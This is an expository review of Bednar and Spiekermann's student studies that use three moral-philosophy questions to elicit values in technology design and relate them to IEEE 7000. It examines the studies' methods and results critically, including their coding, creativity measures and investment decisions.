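# Bednar and Spiekermann's studies of eliciting values for technology with moral philosophy

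## The question and the design of the studies

Value elicitation is the early step in designing a technology in which people identify the values a planned system could support or harm. Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, wanted to know what moral philosophy could contribute to that step. In 2017 and 2018 they had 71 master's students examine a digital product using three questions, taken from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology, and recorded the values each question brought up.

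This work led to three publications, all based on one dataset. Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting values for technology design with moral philosophy*, compared the three questions with one another. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared the answers with product roadmaps (plans of a product's features and technical capabilities over several years) that the same students had drawn up beforehand. *Bridging ethics and technology design*, Bednar's 2023 doctoral dissertation, describes the method most fully and adds data on whether the students would have invested in the products. Where the two papers agree, the second does not confirm the first, because both report the same observation.

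### Lists, preferences and theories

The easiest way to bring values into a design project is to take them from a published list. Bednar cites a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena that found 84 policy documents on AI alone, with eleven values shared among them. Bednar acknowledges that such lists point designers to areas that others have already found morally relevant. But most of the published guidelines concern harms to avoid, so a team that works from them has little reason to ask what good its product might do. A team with a list also tends to focus on the values it contains. And general terms give designers little guidance, since "security" may mean encrypting private data in one project and putting cameras around a house in another.

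Spiekermann gives the example of a digital travel agent. Designers readily think of saving time, which is more or less efficiency, but Spiekermann thinks gaining time is much closer to what users want. Saving time is a mainstream value here, meaning one that comes to mind easily because people talk about it so much. The usual example of a mainstream value is privacy.

The alternative is to start from the people whom the product will affect. Value sensitive design, the older approach of Batya Friedman and colleagues, identifies the direct and indirect stakeholders, the harms and benefits they face, and the values involved. Its proponents define values as "what people consider important in life". Critics have objected that this covers anything people happen to want, whether or not designers ought to provide it. People may value comfort, for instance, but a system built for comfort may still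 damage their health and waste energy.

Bednar reports several versions of this criticism. Manders-Huits argued that designers using value sensitive design risk inferring what is right from what people value, and that they need an explicit ethical theory, especially to decide between conflicting values. Reijers and Gordijn described a dilemma in which designers end up with mere preferences if they begin with stakeholders, or with something arbitrary and possibly dogmatic if they begin with a fixed list of values. Jacobs and Huldtgren likewise called for a moment of ethical reflection and commitment.

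These critics agree that something is missing but disagree about what to add. Jacobs and Huldtgren consider the traditional theories too abstract to apply to particular cases and prefer "mid-level" ones, while Reijers and Gordijn lean towards virtue ethics. Friedman and Hendry, who represent value sensitive design, hold that designers may use any ethical theory and that the choice belongs to the people in the project. Bednar replies that this protects them from the criticism that they picked the wrong theory, but overlooks how much the theories disagree.

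Bednar and Spiekermann propose using three moral theories together. On their view, the abstractness that makes a theory hard to apply when someone needs a verdict is less of a handicap when someone needs ideas. That seems plausible, but it is less clear that the proposal meets the original complaint. A student who answers a utilitarian question about benefits with "comfort" has written down much the same preference that an interviewer would have got from a user, and labelling the form "utilitarian" does not make that preference a justified value. The studies could test only the narrower question of which values people come up with when they think along the lines of each theory.

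The three theories, in the textbook form that the students learned:

Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences and favours whatever brings the most good to the greatest number of people. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill understood that good as pleasure, happiness or well-being. Critics object that utilitarianism lets a large enough benefit to some people justify harm to others.

Virtue ethics is concerned with character. For Aristotle, a virtue such as courage lies between an excess and a deficiency, and only a person with such traits can live in true happiness. Virtue ethicists usually examine the character of the person who acts, which in a design project would be the designer. Bednar and Spiekermann instead asked what the product does to the character of the people it affects.

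In deontology, some actions are duties whatever their consequences. Immanuel Kant tested an action by asking whether the person doing it could want their maxim, the personal rule behind the action, to become a universal law. He also forbade treating people merely as means to an end.

The studies also needed a way to sort the values that came up. An intrinsic value, such as health or freedom, is good in itself. An instrumental value, such as efficiency or ease of use, is good as a means to another value. A virtue is a lasting good trait of character, such as patience. Bednar and Spiekermann count virtues among values.

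### The students and the products

In the winter semester of 2017, 36 students worked alone, 24 examining a smart teddy bear and 12 a bike courier app. Bednar had planned for equal groups, but a few students switched without telling anyone, and Bednar excluded those who handed in incomplete work. In the winter semester of 2018, another 35 students examined a telemedicine platform, in 17 pairs and with one student working alone. The 71 students therefore produced 54 sets of answers, and a "participant" in the telemedicine figures is nearly always two people who discussed their answers.

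The teddy bear was an invented Fisher-Price toy that would talk to children between two and nine. The courier app, modelled on the food delivery company Foodora, would assign jobs to couriers and handle their contracts and pay. For both products, the students read a short brief that cast them as a new product manager who hoped to stay with the company for years and had to make it succeed in the market. The telemedicine platform was a real project. Patients would speak by video to a general practitioner, who would refer them to specialists recommended by other doctors. The start-up's chief executive presented it in class and let the students see an early version. The presentation focused on health and on the need for transparent, independent recommendations, so these teams had heard a good case for several values before they were asked to name any.

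All the participants were students, though Bednar and Spiekermann generously call them young IT professionals in the 2022 paper. They did have relevant training, since their master's programme in information systems requires about 700 hours of computer science and 1,500 hours of business or economics for entry. As evidence of their work experience, Bednar cites a national figure that 74% of master's students at Austrian public universities work at least 20 hours alongside their studies, but nobody seems to have asked these 71 students about their own work. Bednar concedes that they lacked the experience of a real design team, and that senior professionals, engineers or ethicists might have answered differently.

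The students also did the exercises for course credit and, as Bednar and Spiekermann mention, later took an exam on both the roadmap and the ethical task. The credit and the exam gave them reason to try hard and to produce what the lecturers seemed to want.

The participants were information systems students, who imagined how the products would affect people such as children, couriers and patients. No one from those groups took part. This kept the exercise uniform and made the theories easier to compare, but it fell short of what critics of value lists wanted, which was for designers to discover values among the people concerned.

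### From the lectures to the three questions

In both years, the students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation management and roadmapping. They then drew up a roadmap by listing the product's characteristics, ranking them by importance and timing, matching them with the technical capabilities needed, and considering what competitors might do.

Next came six hours on ethics. The lecturers presented several forms of utilitarianism along with the standard objections, illustrated virtue with role models from literature and film, and spent much of the time on Kant's idea of a maxim. Here they gave a warning taken from Hannah Arendt, who reported that Adolf Eichmann had claimed to live by Kantian principles. A maxim is not whatever the ideology of the day demands, and the students were not to ask themselves what a chief executive would want. (The ethical task nonetheless began by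 telling them to step back into the product manager's shoes.)

In the lectures, which drew on a 2016 book by Spiekermann, the students learned to use the three theories to elicit values. The same three questions are part of value-based engineering, Spiekermann's design method, which is closely tied to the IEEE 7000 standard. The students were therefore applying a method they had just learned, in a study that the method's inventor helped to run.

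For the ethics-based task, they returned to the product they had planned and answered the three ethical questions. The wording of the questions changed between the two years. A close paraphrase follows.

| Question | Winter 2017: teddy bear and courier app | Winter 2018: telemedicine platform |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | What benefits and what harms would arise if everyone built or used the product the way you envisaged it, and for whom? | What benefits and what harms could the system bring about in the long run, and for whom? |
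| Virtue-ethical | Which important virtues of the children, or of the couriers, could the product undermine or foster in the long run? | What good and bad traits of behaviour and character could a person develop by using the system in the long run? |
| Deontological | Which of your personal maxims, if you think them universally valid, could an investment in the product undermine or foster? | How could the system support or undermine, in the long run, personal maxims that you think universally valid? |

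The students named a value or virtue for each effect and suggested changes to the product that would protect or strengthen it. In 2017 they typed their answers into a text file with tables, though several ignored the tables and used their own formatting. In 2018 they used an online form that took them through one step at a time, and they finished listing effects before thinking about improvements.

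Some of the wording matters for the results. The virtue-ethical question asks for virtues, or at least character traits, so if it produces more virtues than the other two questions, that is partly because students were asked for them. In 2017 it also covered only the children or the couriers, while the utilitarian question covered every stakeholder. The 2017 instructions also told students that they could leave virtue ethics or deontology blank if they felt that the product touched none of their virtues or maxims, but included no such note for the utilitarian question. These differences in scope and instructions could affect how many ideas each question produced.

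A different problem with the 2018 form was its worked examples, one for each of the three questions and all about the teddy bear. In one, a child never learns to wait because the toy always answers at once, and the form gives patience as the related virtue. The telemedicine teams then named patience too, and Bednar and Spiekermann pick it out as representative of what the ethical questions added for that product. Perhaps the teams would have thought of it without the example, since people do wait for doctors, but it is hard to know. In another example, the toy reduces a child's contact with other children, and the form gives "social skills" as the related value. When the researchers later sorted the answers, they decided that social skills are a personal ability, not a value. Bednar reports that participants struggled with the concept of a value, and this example may have added to their confusion.

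Every student answered the utilitarian question first, then the virtue-ethical one, then the deontological one. Bednar explains that in two small pilot studies, which the dissertation does not report in detail, the utilitarian question had produced the most ideas and the deontological one had been the most critical, so it seemed good to start with the former and end with the latter. This order is sensible for a workshop but makes the questions harder to compare, because by the last one students are tired and have already given the obvious ideas. The researchers tried to allow for this with a separate count of only the ideas that a participant had not given before. A small follow-up in 2021 gave each student just one theory, though it dealt with investment decisions.

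The studies lack two other comparisons. All participants drew up the roadmap before answering the ethical questions, so no group answered those questions without having done the roadmap first. And no group was simply asked which values matter, without a moral theory. Such a group would have shown what the theories add, which is relevant because value sensitive design was criticized for eliciting values without a theory.

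### From written ideas to values

The two tasks together produced 2,119 written ideas. Some students explained an effect at length, while others wrote a word or two, and many attached several values to a single idea. To make the answers comparable, Bednar and a student assistant developed a common set of labels from the 2017 students' answers.

A value idea is one effect, written down by a participant, that the coders related to a value or virtue. For example, if a student wrote that the teddy bear passes on a child's data, the coders would label the idea "privacy" and mark the value as harmed. If the same student added that the bear's microphone picks up the family's conversations, that would be a second value idea about privacy. Privacy is one of the intrinsic values. The researchers also assigned each value to a value class, which for privacy is individual. The other classes are social,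 technical, economic and environmental, along with combinations such as social and individual for trust.

The researchers distinguished intrinsic from instrumental values by asking what each value is good for. If there was no answer, they classed the value as intrinsic. Health is an easy case, but privacy is more doubtful, since many people would say it is good for something, such as keeping control over one's life. Bednar quotes a passage in which Reijers and Gordijn imagine a hedonist utilitarian who values privacy for the pleasure of being left alone in intimate situations, which makes it instrumental. The researchers had to classify privacy as one or the other, and the reported share of intrinsic values depends on a number of such decisions.

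About a quarter of the ideas (26.6%) turned out not to concern values at all. Joy, as the students used the word, described a passing feeling. Curiosity can lead people to learn and can also lead them to pry, so the researchers did not count it as a virtue. The dissertation's full breakdown, which leaves the direction of the effect aside, looks like this:

| Group | Number of labels | Share of the 2,119 ideas | Examples |
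|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic values | 25 | 26.8% | freedom, health, safety |
| Instrumental values | 42 | 30.0% | accuracy, transparency, convenience |
| Virtues | 47 | 16.7% | considerateness, kindness |
| Personal characteristics and abilities | 13 | 4.8% | curiosity, social skills |
| Emotions | 13 | 3.1% | joy, feeling rejected |
| Product characteristics | 45 | 18.7% | scheduling function, notifications |

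Two research assistants trained for 15 hours and then independently labelled the ideas for the teddy bear and the courier app. To see how consistently they applied the labels, Bednar measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. The formula is κ = (A − C) / (N − C), where A is the number of ideas on which they agreed, C is the number on which they would be expected to agree by chance, and N is the total. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a first sample, kappa was 0.74 for the teddy bear and 0.78 for the app. On the complete data it was 0.69 and 0.65, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement, though the assistants still labelled many ideas differently. They resolved these differences in discussion with Bednar.

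Bednar and Spiekermann themselves coded the 809 ideas for the telemedicine platform and agreed on 81.8% at the first attempt. This is a plain percentage, which Bednar elsewhere calls too lenient because it ignores chance. With so many labels to choose from, chance matches should be fairly rare, so the missing correction probably matters less than the fact that the coders had designed the study. The same two people then sorted the labels into groups and value classes, discussing disagreements until they had resolved them all. They give no agreement figure for that sorting, although every result about intrinsic values, virtues or value classes depends on it.

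The number of values differs between the publications, mostly because of how they were counted. The coders ended up with 272 labels if "privacy, harmed" and "privacy, fostered" count as two. Merging the harmed and fostered versions leaves 185 labels, of which 114 are values or virtues according to the dissertation and 113 according to the 2022 paper. Bednar and Spiekermann give 187 values in the 2023 paper, apparently because they counted the harmed and fostered versions separately there.

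## How the ethical questions compared with a product roadmap

In their 2023 paper, Bednar and Spiekermann tested whether the ethical questions add anything to ordinary product planning by counting the values in students' answers and in the roadmaps the same students had drawn up before the ethics lectures. The ethical questions produced more values and more varied ones. They also produced about ten possible harms per participant, while the roadmaps contained none. It is much harder to say how much of the difference is due to moral philosophy.

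### The roadmap as a baseline

Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that they could have compared the ethical questions with a newer planning method. They chose the roadmap mainly because companies use it. In an industry survey they cite, 89% of product managers listed maintaining the roadmap among their activities, and they spent about 12 hours a month planning and communicating it. Technology hypes still drive much of this planning, so roadmaps are also likely to leave values out. Researchers have also studied roadmaps at length, while research on methods such as design thinking, which starts from users' needs, has lagged behind practice.

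In the roadmap task, students had to place features on a five-year time axis. Nobody asked them for values, so the coders looked for values in the features. If a student wanted encryption or a "secure system", for example, the coders recorded a value idea about security. They found values in 44.9% of the roadmap entries and treated the rest, such as a search engine, as plain product characteristics. In the ethics-based task, 85.9% of the entries were value ideas, but students had to name a value or virtue for each effect in that task.

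### Three measures of creativity

Bednar and Spiekermann treat finding values as a creative task and borrow their measures from the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who saw creativity as the ability to produce many new answers to an open question.

Fluency is the number of value ideas a participant gives, and flexibility is the number of value classes those ideas cover. A student who names ease of use and IT security scores 1 for flexibility because both are technical values. Adding human contact, a social value, raises the score to 2.

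Originality takes a little more arithmetic. For each idea, the researchers worked out the share of participants on the same product who had named it. If a participant has k ideas, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares for those ideas, then

originality = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

Suppose a student has three ideas, which 75%, 50% and 25% of the participants named. The average share is 50%, so the student scores 0.5. If everyone else had also named all of a student's ideas, that student would score 0.

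The score measures how rare an idea is, not how useful. If one of the 24 students who considered the teddy bear wrote down a useless idea that nobody else had, it would still score 0.96. Bednar and Spiekermann mention the view that real creativity needs a balance between originality and usefulness, but they had more than 1,500 ideas, too many for judges to rate one by one. Bednar adds that a count of ideas doesn't show whether they are feasible, and that a single idea is sometimes enough to guide the design of a new system.

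The scores also depend on how finely the coders divided the ideas. They used nearly twice as many labels for virtues as for intrinsic values, although the students wrote considerably more about intrinsic values. Fewer people share each label when the labels are narrower, so a task that draws out virtues may look more original partly because of the coding.

### The results

Besides the three creativity measures, the researchers counted stakeholder groups and adverse effects, and Bednar also counted ideas for product features. The table gives the mean per participant, or per team for the telemedicine platform (N = 54). The figures for the ethics-based task are corrected to leave out anything the same participant had already given in an earlier task.

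| Measure | Roadmap | Ethics-based task |
|---|---|---|
| Value ideas (fluency) | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Value classes (flexibility) | 2.09 | 4.30 |
| Originality | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.33 | 4.94 |
| Adverse effects | 0 | 10.02 |
| Product ideas | 12.00 | 24.44 |

(In the text of the dissertation, Bednar gives 4.59 value classes for the ethics-based task, but the dissertation's own table has 4.30, like the paper.)

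Participants' ideas were more original in the ethics-based task, where about 40% of them came up with the average idea, compared with about 70% for the roadmap. At least 75% of participants mentioned ease of use in their roadmaps, while fewer than 10% thought of gratefulness or tactfulness in response to the ethical questions.

Bednar and Spiekermann say the ethical questions produced "more than three times" and "more than four times" as many value ideas as the roadmap. Both figures are correct, but only theLower one excludes repeated ideas. The corrected mean, without repeats, is 17.78 ideas per participant, 3.3 times the roadmap's 5.39. With repeats, the ethics-based task produced 1,264 ideas, or about 23 per participant, which is 4.3 times the roadmap figure. The lower ratio is the fairer measure of what the ethical questions added because it counts only new ideas.

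The kinds of values also changed. Technical values, such as ease of use or durability, made up 61.9% of the 291 value ideas in the roadmaps but only 4.7% of the ideas in the ethics-based task. Individual values, such as free time and control, rose from 18.9% to 51.0%, and social values, such as community, rose from 2.4% to 10.5%. The share of economic values was similar in both tasks (15.1% and 13.7%), and environmental values were rare in both.

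The number of technical values fell from about 180 to about 60, so their smaller share was not only due to the list being longer. The coding may explain some of this fall. In the ethics-based task, students wrote their proposed product changes in a separate field, and Bednar did not include those entries among the coded ideas. Encryption therefore counted as a technical value when a student put it in a roadmap, but if a student proposed it in the ethics-based task to protect a child's privacy, only privacy counted.

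### Repeated ideas

Removing repeats makes the ethics-based task look less productive than it was, which is a sensible precaution when comparing it with the roadmap. It is less fair to the three ethical questions when they are compared with one another, because whichever question comes later loses every idea it shares with an earlier one. The dissertation's figures for each product make it possible to work out the averages before the correction:

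| Question | All value ideas, mean | Corrected mean | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10.8 | 9.33 | 14% |
| Virtue-ethical | 7.1 | 5.94 | 17% |
| Deontological | 5.5 | 2.50 | 54% |

Over half of the deontological value ideas were therefore repeats. Bednar finds these repeats somewhat useful, because a value that comes up again from a different moral angle may deserve more attention from designers. But the fixed order of the questions may explain many of them. If the deontological question had come first, only the ideas already in the roadmap would have counted as repeats, and some ideas from the other two questions would have become repeats instead.

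The correction probably favours the ethics-based task on originality. Students are likely to repeat common ideas, such as privacy, so removing repeats leaves a rarer selection. Bednar and Spiekermann do not report originality with the repeats left in, so it is hard to know how much the correction contributed to the rise from 0.30 to 0.60. Removing repeats may also help explain why the deontological answers scored highest, at 0.69, against 0.67 for virtue ethics and 0.54 for utilitarianism, since only two or three ideas per participant remained to be scored by that stage.

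### Other differences between the two tasks

Before the students answered the ethical questions, they had already thought about the product, and the ethics lectures had taught them how to find values. They also answered three rounds of ethical questions but produced only one roadmap.

The ethics forms also gave students more room to answer. The 2017 roadmap form had seven numbered lines for product characteristics, while the ethics forms had six tables of a dozen or more rows each, and students could add more. In 2018, the online roadmap form accepted up to 50 characteristics, and the telemedicine roadmaps contained an average of 7.72 value ideas, compared with 3.92 for the courier app and 4.37 for the teddy bear. The form may not be the reason for the increase, since the telemedicine students also worked in pairs on a real product, and one team contributed 26 value ideas. Still, having only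 seven lines probably affected how much students wrote.

The comparison is weakest for adverse effects, because only the ethics-based task explicitly asked students for harms. Bednar and Spiekermann had expected fewer harms in the roadmaps but were surprised to find none, and they conclude that roadmaps encourage an overly optimistic view of technology. That may be true, but a roadmap is a list of things to build, so it has no obvious place for harms. A student who worried about hackers would have written down a security feature, which the coders counted as a positive value idea. IT security was the most frequent value idea across the three products, so at least some students had probably thought of a danger but recorded only the feature meant to prevent it.

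The number of stakeholder groups named in the roadmaps gives a rough test of what a plain prompt can do. The telemedicine teams had to list the people affected before they drew up their roadmaps, while the 2017 students did so only afterwards. The telemedicine roadmaps mentioned 3.94 stakeholder groups on average, against 1.42 for the courier app and 1.58 for the teddy bear. Bednar thinks the change in instructions may have caused the increase, and suggests that listing stakeholders first might help whatever planning method a team uses. The product and the teamwork could also have contributed. The ethical questions still added something, because the telemedicine teams mentioned society or the public 20 times in the ethics-based task and never in their roadmaps.

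The researchers ran an analysis of variance, a test that compares the average difference between tasks with the variation among participants. All the differences between the two tasks were highly significant (p < 0.001). For value ideas the effect size was 0.73, so switching tasks accounted for 73% of the variation that the rest of the model left unexplained. Bednar concedes that, by the usual criteria, the fixed order rules out this kind of test, and asks readers to interpret the results cautiously. Even a flawless test would have shown only that the two tasks produced different answers, not which of the many differences between the tasks was responsible.

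### The missing group

The most important limitation of this comparison is that no group looked for values without a moral theory. A comparable group would have needed the same amount of time, the same space on the form, and the same requests for harms, benefits and the people affected. Without such a group, readers cannot separate the effect of moral theory from the effect of asking people about values.

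The utilitarian question gives some reason to think that plain questions would have done well. Its 2018 wording is not very utilitarian, because it asks about benefits and harms but does not ask students to add them up or to seek the greatest good of the greatest number. Someone who knew no moral philosophy might ask the same thing. Yet students answering this question came up with more than half of the new value ideas (9.33 of 17.78), half of the new product ideas and about two-thirds of the new stakeholder groups (3.31 of 4.94), though it also had the advantage of coming first. More than half of the value sensitive design projects that Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed already included an analysis of harms and benefits.

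Virtue ethics is more likely to have made a difference. People asked about harms and benefits would seldom write "tactfulness", and someone has to think of asking about character. But the useful part might be the question itself, in which case a design team could ask it without the lectures.

Bednar nearly makes this point in the dissertation, attributing the more balanced view of each product to both the ethical theories and the "explicit instructions" to look for benefits and harms. Bednar later remarks that asking directly about harms or stakeholders works very well. If so, adding a question to the form about what could go wrong may partly correct an over-optimistic roadmap.

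### The case for value-based roadmapping

Bednar and Spiekermann respond to some of these objections. They removed repeated ideas, which they hope made the two sets of answers nearly independent, and they left several weeks between the tasks (two, according to the 2017 instructions). The gap should have reduced fatigue, but it also gave students time to think about the product. Removing repeats doesn't correct for any new ideas students had because they were considering the product a second time.

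Their best reply is that companies will go on using roadmaps, so it is worth knowing whether a session on ethics afterwards brings up values that the roadmap missed. The fixed order matters much less for that purpose, because a company would probably follow the same order. The session clearly did bring up new values with these students. But the study does not show whether a simpler session, with plain questions and no philosophy, would have worked as well.

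Based on these results, Bednar and Spiekermann propose "value-based roadmapping". A team would sketch a first version of the product with an ordinary roadmap, then use the ethical questions to review and refine it before managers decide what the developers should work on. They think it would be even better for the team to alternate between the two. The final roadmap would not have to include every value, but the team would at least have considered those left out.

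The product ideas come closest to testing this proposal. Bednar found that the average roadmap contained 12 ideas for features and that the ethics-based task added about 24 more. The telemedicine teams raised that average by adding 42, compared with 13 for the courier app and 16 for the teddy bear. The telemedicine teams' online form had space for up to ten improvements for each effect they had identified, and Bednar suspects that this encouraged them to write more. The students never drew up a second roadmap, so they did not have to decide which of the added ideas to include in the five-year plan.

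## Investment decisions and the elicitation step of IEEE 7000

Bednar and Spiekermann also asked the students whether they would invest in the product, first after the roadmap and then after each ethical question. The answers give some idea of whether finding harms changed the students' willingness to invest. Many students became unwilling to invest in the teddy bear and the courier app, while most of the telemedicine teams remained willing.

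### Willingness to invest

Bednar reports that around 90% of the students would have invested in the teddy bear or the courier app after the roadmap, but only 50% to 60% would have by the end. For the telemedicine platform, between 61.1% and 72.2% would have invested in the original design. The share was 83.3% in the final decision, which concerned an improved version with all the teams' own suggestions built in.

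Bednar also counted how often each earlier decision matched the same participant's final one. For the teddy bear, we can work out from these counts how many students would have invested at each stage.

| Would invest after | Teddy bear (24 students) | Telemedicine platform (18 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | 21 | 13 |
| Utilitarian question | 19 | 13 |
| Virtue-ethical question | 17 | 13 |
| Deontological question | 13 | 11 |
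| Final decision | 15 | 15 (improved design) |

Eight students who had wanted to invest in the teddy bear after the roadmap had decided against it by the end, and two had switched from no to yes. These changes can't be calculated the same way for the courier app, because the yes and no counts imply at least 12 final decisions and only 11 students gave one. The missing answer also explains why the dissertation gives two figures for the share of courier app students whose roadmap decision matched their final one, 41.7% in the text (5 of 12) and 45.5% in the table (5 of 11).

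In 2017, more than 90% of the students made the same final decision as they had after the deontological question. This is weak evidence that deontology influenced them, since they answered that question last before making their final decision. For the teddy bear, the decision after the virtue-ethical question matched the final decision just as often.

On the 2017 forms, students were also asked for harms, benefits and product improvements together, so it is unclear whether they were judging the product as planned or as improved. They were answering the same question for the fifth time, with no money at stake.

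### Weighing harms against benefits

To see whether decisions followed from the effects that students had listed, Bednar calculated a standardized net value effect:

net value effect = (positive − negative) / (positive + negative)

A student with six positive and three negative value ideas scores (6 − 3) / 9 = 0.33. The score runs from −1, when every idea is a harm, to 1, when every idea is a benefit. Each cell below gives the mean for participants who would invest, followed by the mean for those who would not.

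| Product | Utilitarian | Virtue-ethical | Deontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier app | 0.22 / −0.07 | 0.19 / −0.48 | 0.03 / −0.31 |
| Teddy bear | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.00 / −0.39 | −0.15 / −0.47 |
| Telemedicine platform | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.04 / −0.18 | 0.39 / 0.01 |

Those willing to invest had the higher mean in all nine comparisons, though in two of them, both for the utilitarian question, the gap was almost zero. Bednar concludes that decisions correlated with the balance of effects but did not simply follow it. Students' opinions of the product could also have influenced which effects they identified. They had already made one investment decision after the roadmap, and someone who disliked the product may have looked harder for harms.

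The telemedicine teams' individual answers fit the score less well. After the three ethical questions, the 18 teams made 54 decisions about whether to invest in the original design. They refused 17 times, including ten times when they had just listed more benefits than harms. They agreed 37 times, but only five times after listing more harms than benefits. Three teams made most of the ten refusals, so these don't show a general pattern of caution, but they do show that a simple count of benefits and harms explains little.

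One problem is that the score gives every idea the same weight, so a leak of medical records counts as much as a confusing menu.

### The 2021 follow-up

Because every student in the main study had answered the ethical questions in the same order, Bednar ran a small follow-up in the summer semester of 2021. Thirty-one new students drew up a roadmap for the courier app, and each then answered only one ethical question. Before and after answering it, they said whether they would invest. They then said whether they would invest if the company made all the changes they had suggested.

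| Group | Would invest in original design | Would invest in adapted design |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (11 students) | 4 | 11 |
| Virtue-ethical (12 students) | 4 | 11 |
| Deontological (8 students) | 2 | 6 |

Of the 31 participants, 21 would have invested before the ethical question and only ten would afterwards. This drop is the clearest sign in the dissertation that the exercise could change people's minds, although no comparison group reconsidered the product without a moral theory.

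The evidence about deontology is much weaker. The deontological group had the highest refusal rate, six out of eight, and Bednar takes this as support for the view that deontology makes people more critical. But if one more student in that group had agreed to invest, it would have been the most willing of the three, at 37.5%. The figures from before the ethical question also combine all three groups, so the deontological group may have been more sceptical from the start.

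With their own changes included, 28 students would have invested. (The text of the dissertation gives 27, but the group figures add up to 28.) The students did not have to say what the changes would cost or whether they would work. In an example Bednar gives from the main study, a student worried that the teddy bear might harm a child's relationship with their parents. The student proposed that the bear interview the child about the parents and, if the answers were too short, ask the parents to spend more time with the child.

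### Were the telemedicine teams biased?

The telemedicine teams had to explain each investment decision in writing. Two teams decided against investing every time, mainly for commercial reasons. One thought the platform could not compete with patients' trust in their own doctor. The other saw no convincing way to make money and expected legal and technical obstacles. After the virtue-ethical question, however, it objected instead that patients might use the platform to get medication and sick notes.

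Bednar found three kinds of reasoning among the teams that agreed to invest at least some of the time. Some weighed harms against benefits. Others mentioned only the benefits, which Bednar calls a positivity bias. In the third kind, teams left out the ethical analysis and appealed to the future of the technology. One team, for example, called the start-up a precursor of "a revolutionized medical system". Bednar calls this a pro-technology innovation bias and suspects that the chief executive's presentation in class encouraged it.

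The written explanations give some support to this diagnosis. After the virtue-ethical question, one team listed eight benefits and 11 harms, including possible damage to patients' trust and doctors' honesty. It chose to invest, reasoning that users should get a high-quality service that protected their privacy, which hardly addresses those harms.

Even so, investing despite known harms can be a considered judgement. A team may think that better access to specialists outweighs a longer list of minor problems, or that it can fix the problems while building the product. Bednar partly accepts this by objecting elsewhere in the dissertation that students relied too much on the *number* of pros and cons. The high rate of investment also cannot by itself show a bias, because nobody knows what the right decision was, and the telemedicine platform may have been a better idea than a talking bear that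 records children.

Bednar also finds it revealing that only eight of the 54 decisions, about 15%, changed from no to yes once teams took their improvements into account. But 37 of the decisions were already yes, so only 17 could have changed, and eight of those, nearly half, did. In the follow-up, 18 of 21 refusals changed. The telemedicine teams were still harder to win over, but they did not ignore their improvements as much as the 15% suggests.

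A better test of the bias would give two groups the same product and let only one group meet the chief executive. It would also ask separately whether the product is a good business and whether anyone should build it, because the students had to answer both questions with a single yes or no.

### The elicitation step of IEEE 7000

Companies that use Spiekermann's method, value-based engineering, make a similar decision about further investment during the early, exploratory phase, when they collect and rank values. IEEE 7000 provides a standard process for this kind of work. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, approved it in June 2021, and the international standards organizations ISO and IEC adopted it in November 2022. The standard is voluntary and covers all kinds of products and services, including AI systems.

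Teams start by describing the planned system and the setting in which people will use it. They then elicit values with three questions, which Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, give roughly as follows:

- **Utilitarian:** Which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it on a large scale?
- **Virtue-ethical:** What long-term effect would such use have on the character of the people affected?
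- **Deontological:** Which personal maxims or value priorities would the system affect that the project team considers important enough to preserve in society?

If the local culture has an ethical tradition that goes beyond these theories, the standard encourages teams to add a fourth question based on it. An earlier account of the method, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020), required the fourth question.

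The questions in the 2020 version also differed from those the students had answered. The virtue-ethical question covered only damage to character, a restriction Bednar traces to the students' sometimes naive hopes, such as the idea that tracking couriers would make them more truthful. The students had used the deontological question to find values, but in the 2020 version people were told to choose, from the values already named, those they would want a universal law to protect.

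Spiekermann and Winkler call for the project team to answer the questions with a broad group of critical stakeholder representatives, who should be able to speak freely and on equal terms. For the telemedicine platform, they report a list of 20 stakeholders, including elderly people without internet access, uninsured members of foreign minorities, and young doctors who did not yet have the reputation to earn a good rating.

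A specialist called a Value Lead guides the work and is supposed to keep existing lists of values from influencing the answers. As evidence of that influence, Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups of students who examined a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. The group that had read a list of values picked privacy as the main ethical challenge. The other group had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, and it found that helpfulness mattered most. The visit may well explain the difference better than the list.

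### From values to requirements

The value expert then sorts the answers by identifying core values, which are usually intrinsic, and grouping under each one the more specific qualities that support or undermine it. Anonymity and control over one's data, for example, both belong under privacy. In the telemedicine case, Spiekermann and Winkler count 467 positive and negative value effects, which the expert reduced to 14 groups over several days. The values repeated most often became the core values, although Spiekermann and Winkler warn that this can hide important values that few people mention.

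The expert then uses law and philosophy to fill gaps. For example, stakeholders may object to a company selling recordings of their voices but not know everything that European data protection law covers.

Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the executives and representatives consider whether the system is good for society, whether it treats people merely as a means, and whether leaders can accept the priorities under their own maxims. They also consider the company's principles and mission, the environment and existing ethical guidelines. In the fashion shop, this step could move privacy back up the ranking even if customers cared more about helpfulness.

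Finally, the team turns the values into verifiable requirements. If privacy depends on informed consent, the team might require that users can find the information at once and that laypeople can understand it. The team asks what could prevent this and designs technical controls against each threat. Some requirements concern the organization, since a help button in a shop app is useless without enough staff to respond. A written register links each technical decision to the value behind it.

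### How well the findings support the standard

Bednar presents the studies as empirical support for value-based engineering and says their findings also informed IEEE 7000. The studies most strongly support asking several questions together. The virtue-ethical question elicited 44 of the 47 virtues in the data, and a team that asked only about benefits and harms would probably have missed many of them.

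Teams using the standard may overlook environmental and social values. Only 1.1% of the students' value ideas in the ethics-based task were environmental. The ranking criteria include the environment, but a team may have no environmental value to rank by that stage unless the expert has added one. Bednar suggests naming the environment in the utilitarian question or treating it as a stakeholder throughout, which seems an easy fix. Social values were also much rarer than individual ones. A fourth question from a less individualist tradition might elicit more social values, but the students never answered such a question.

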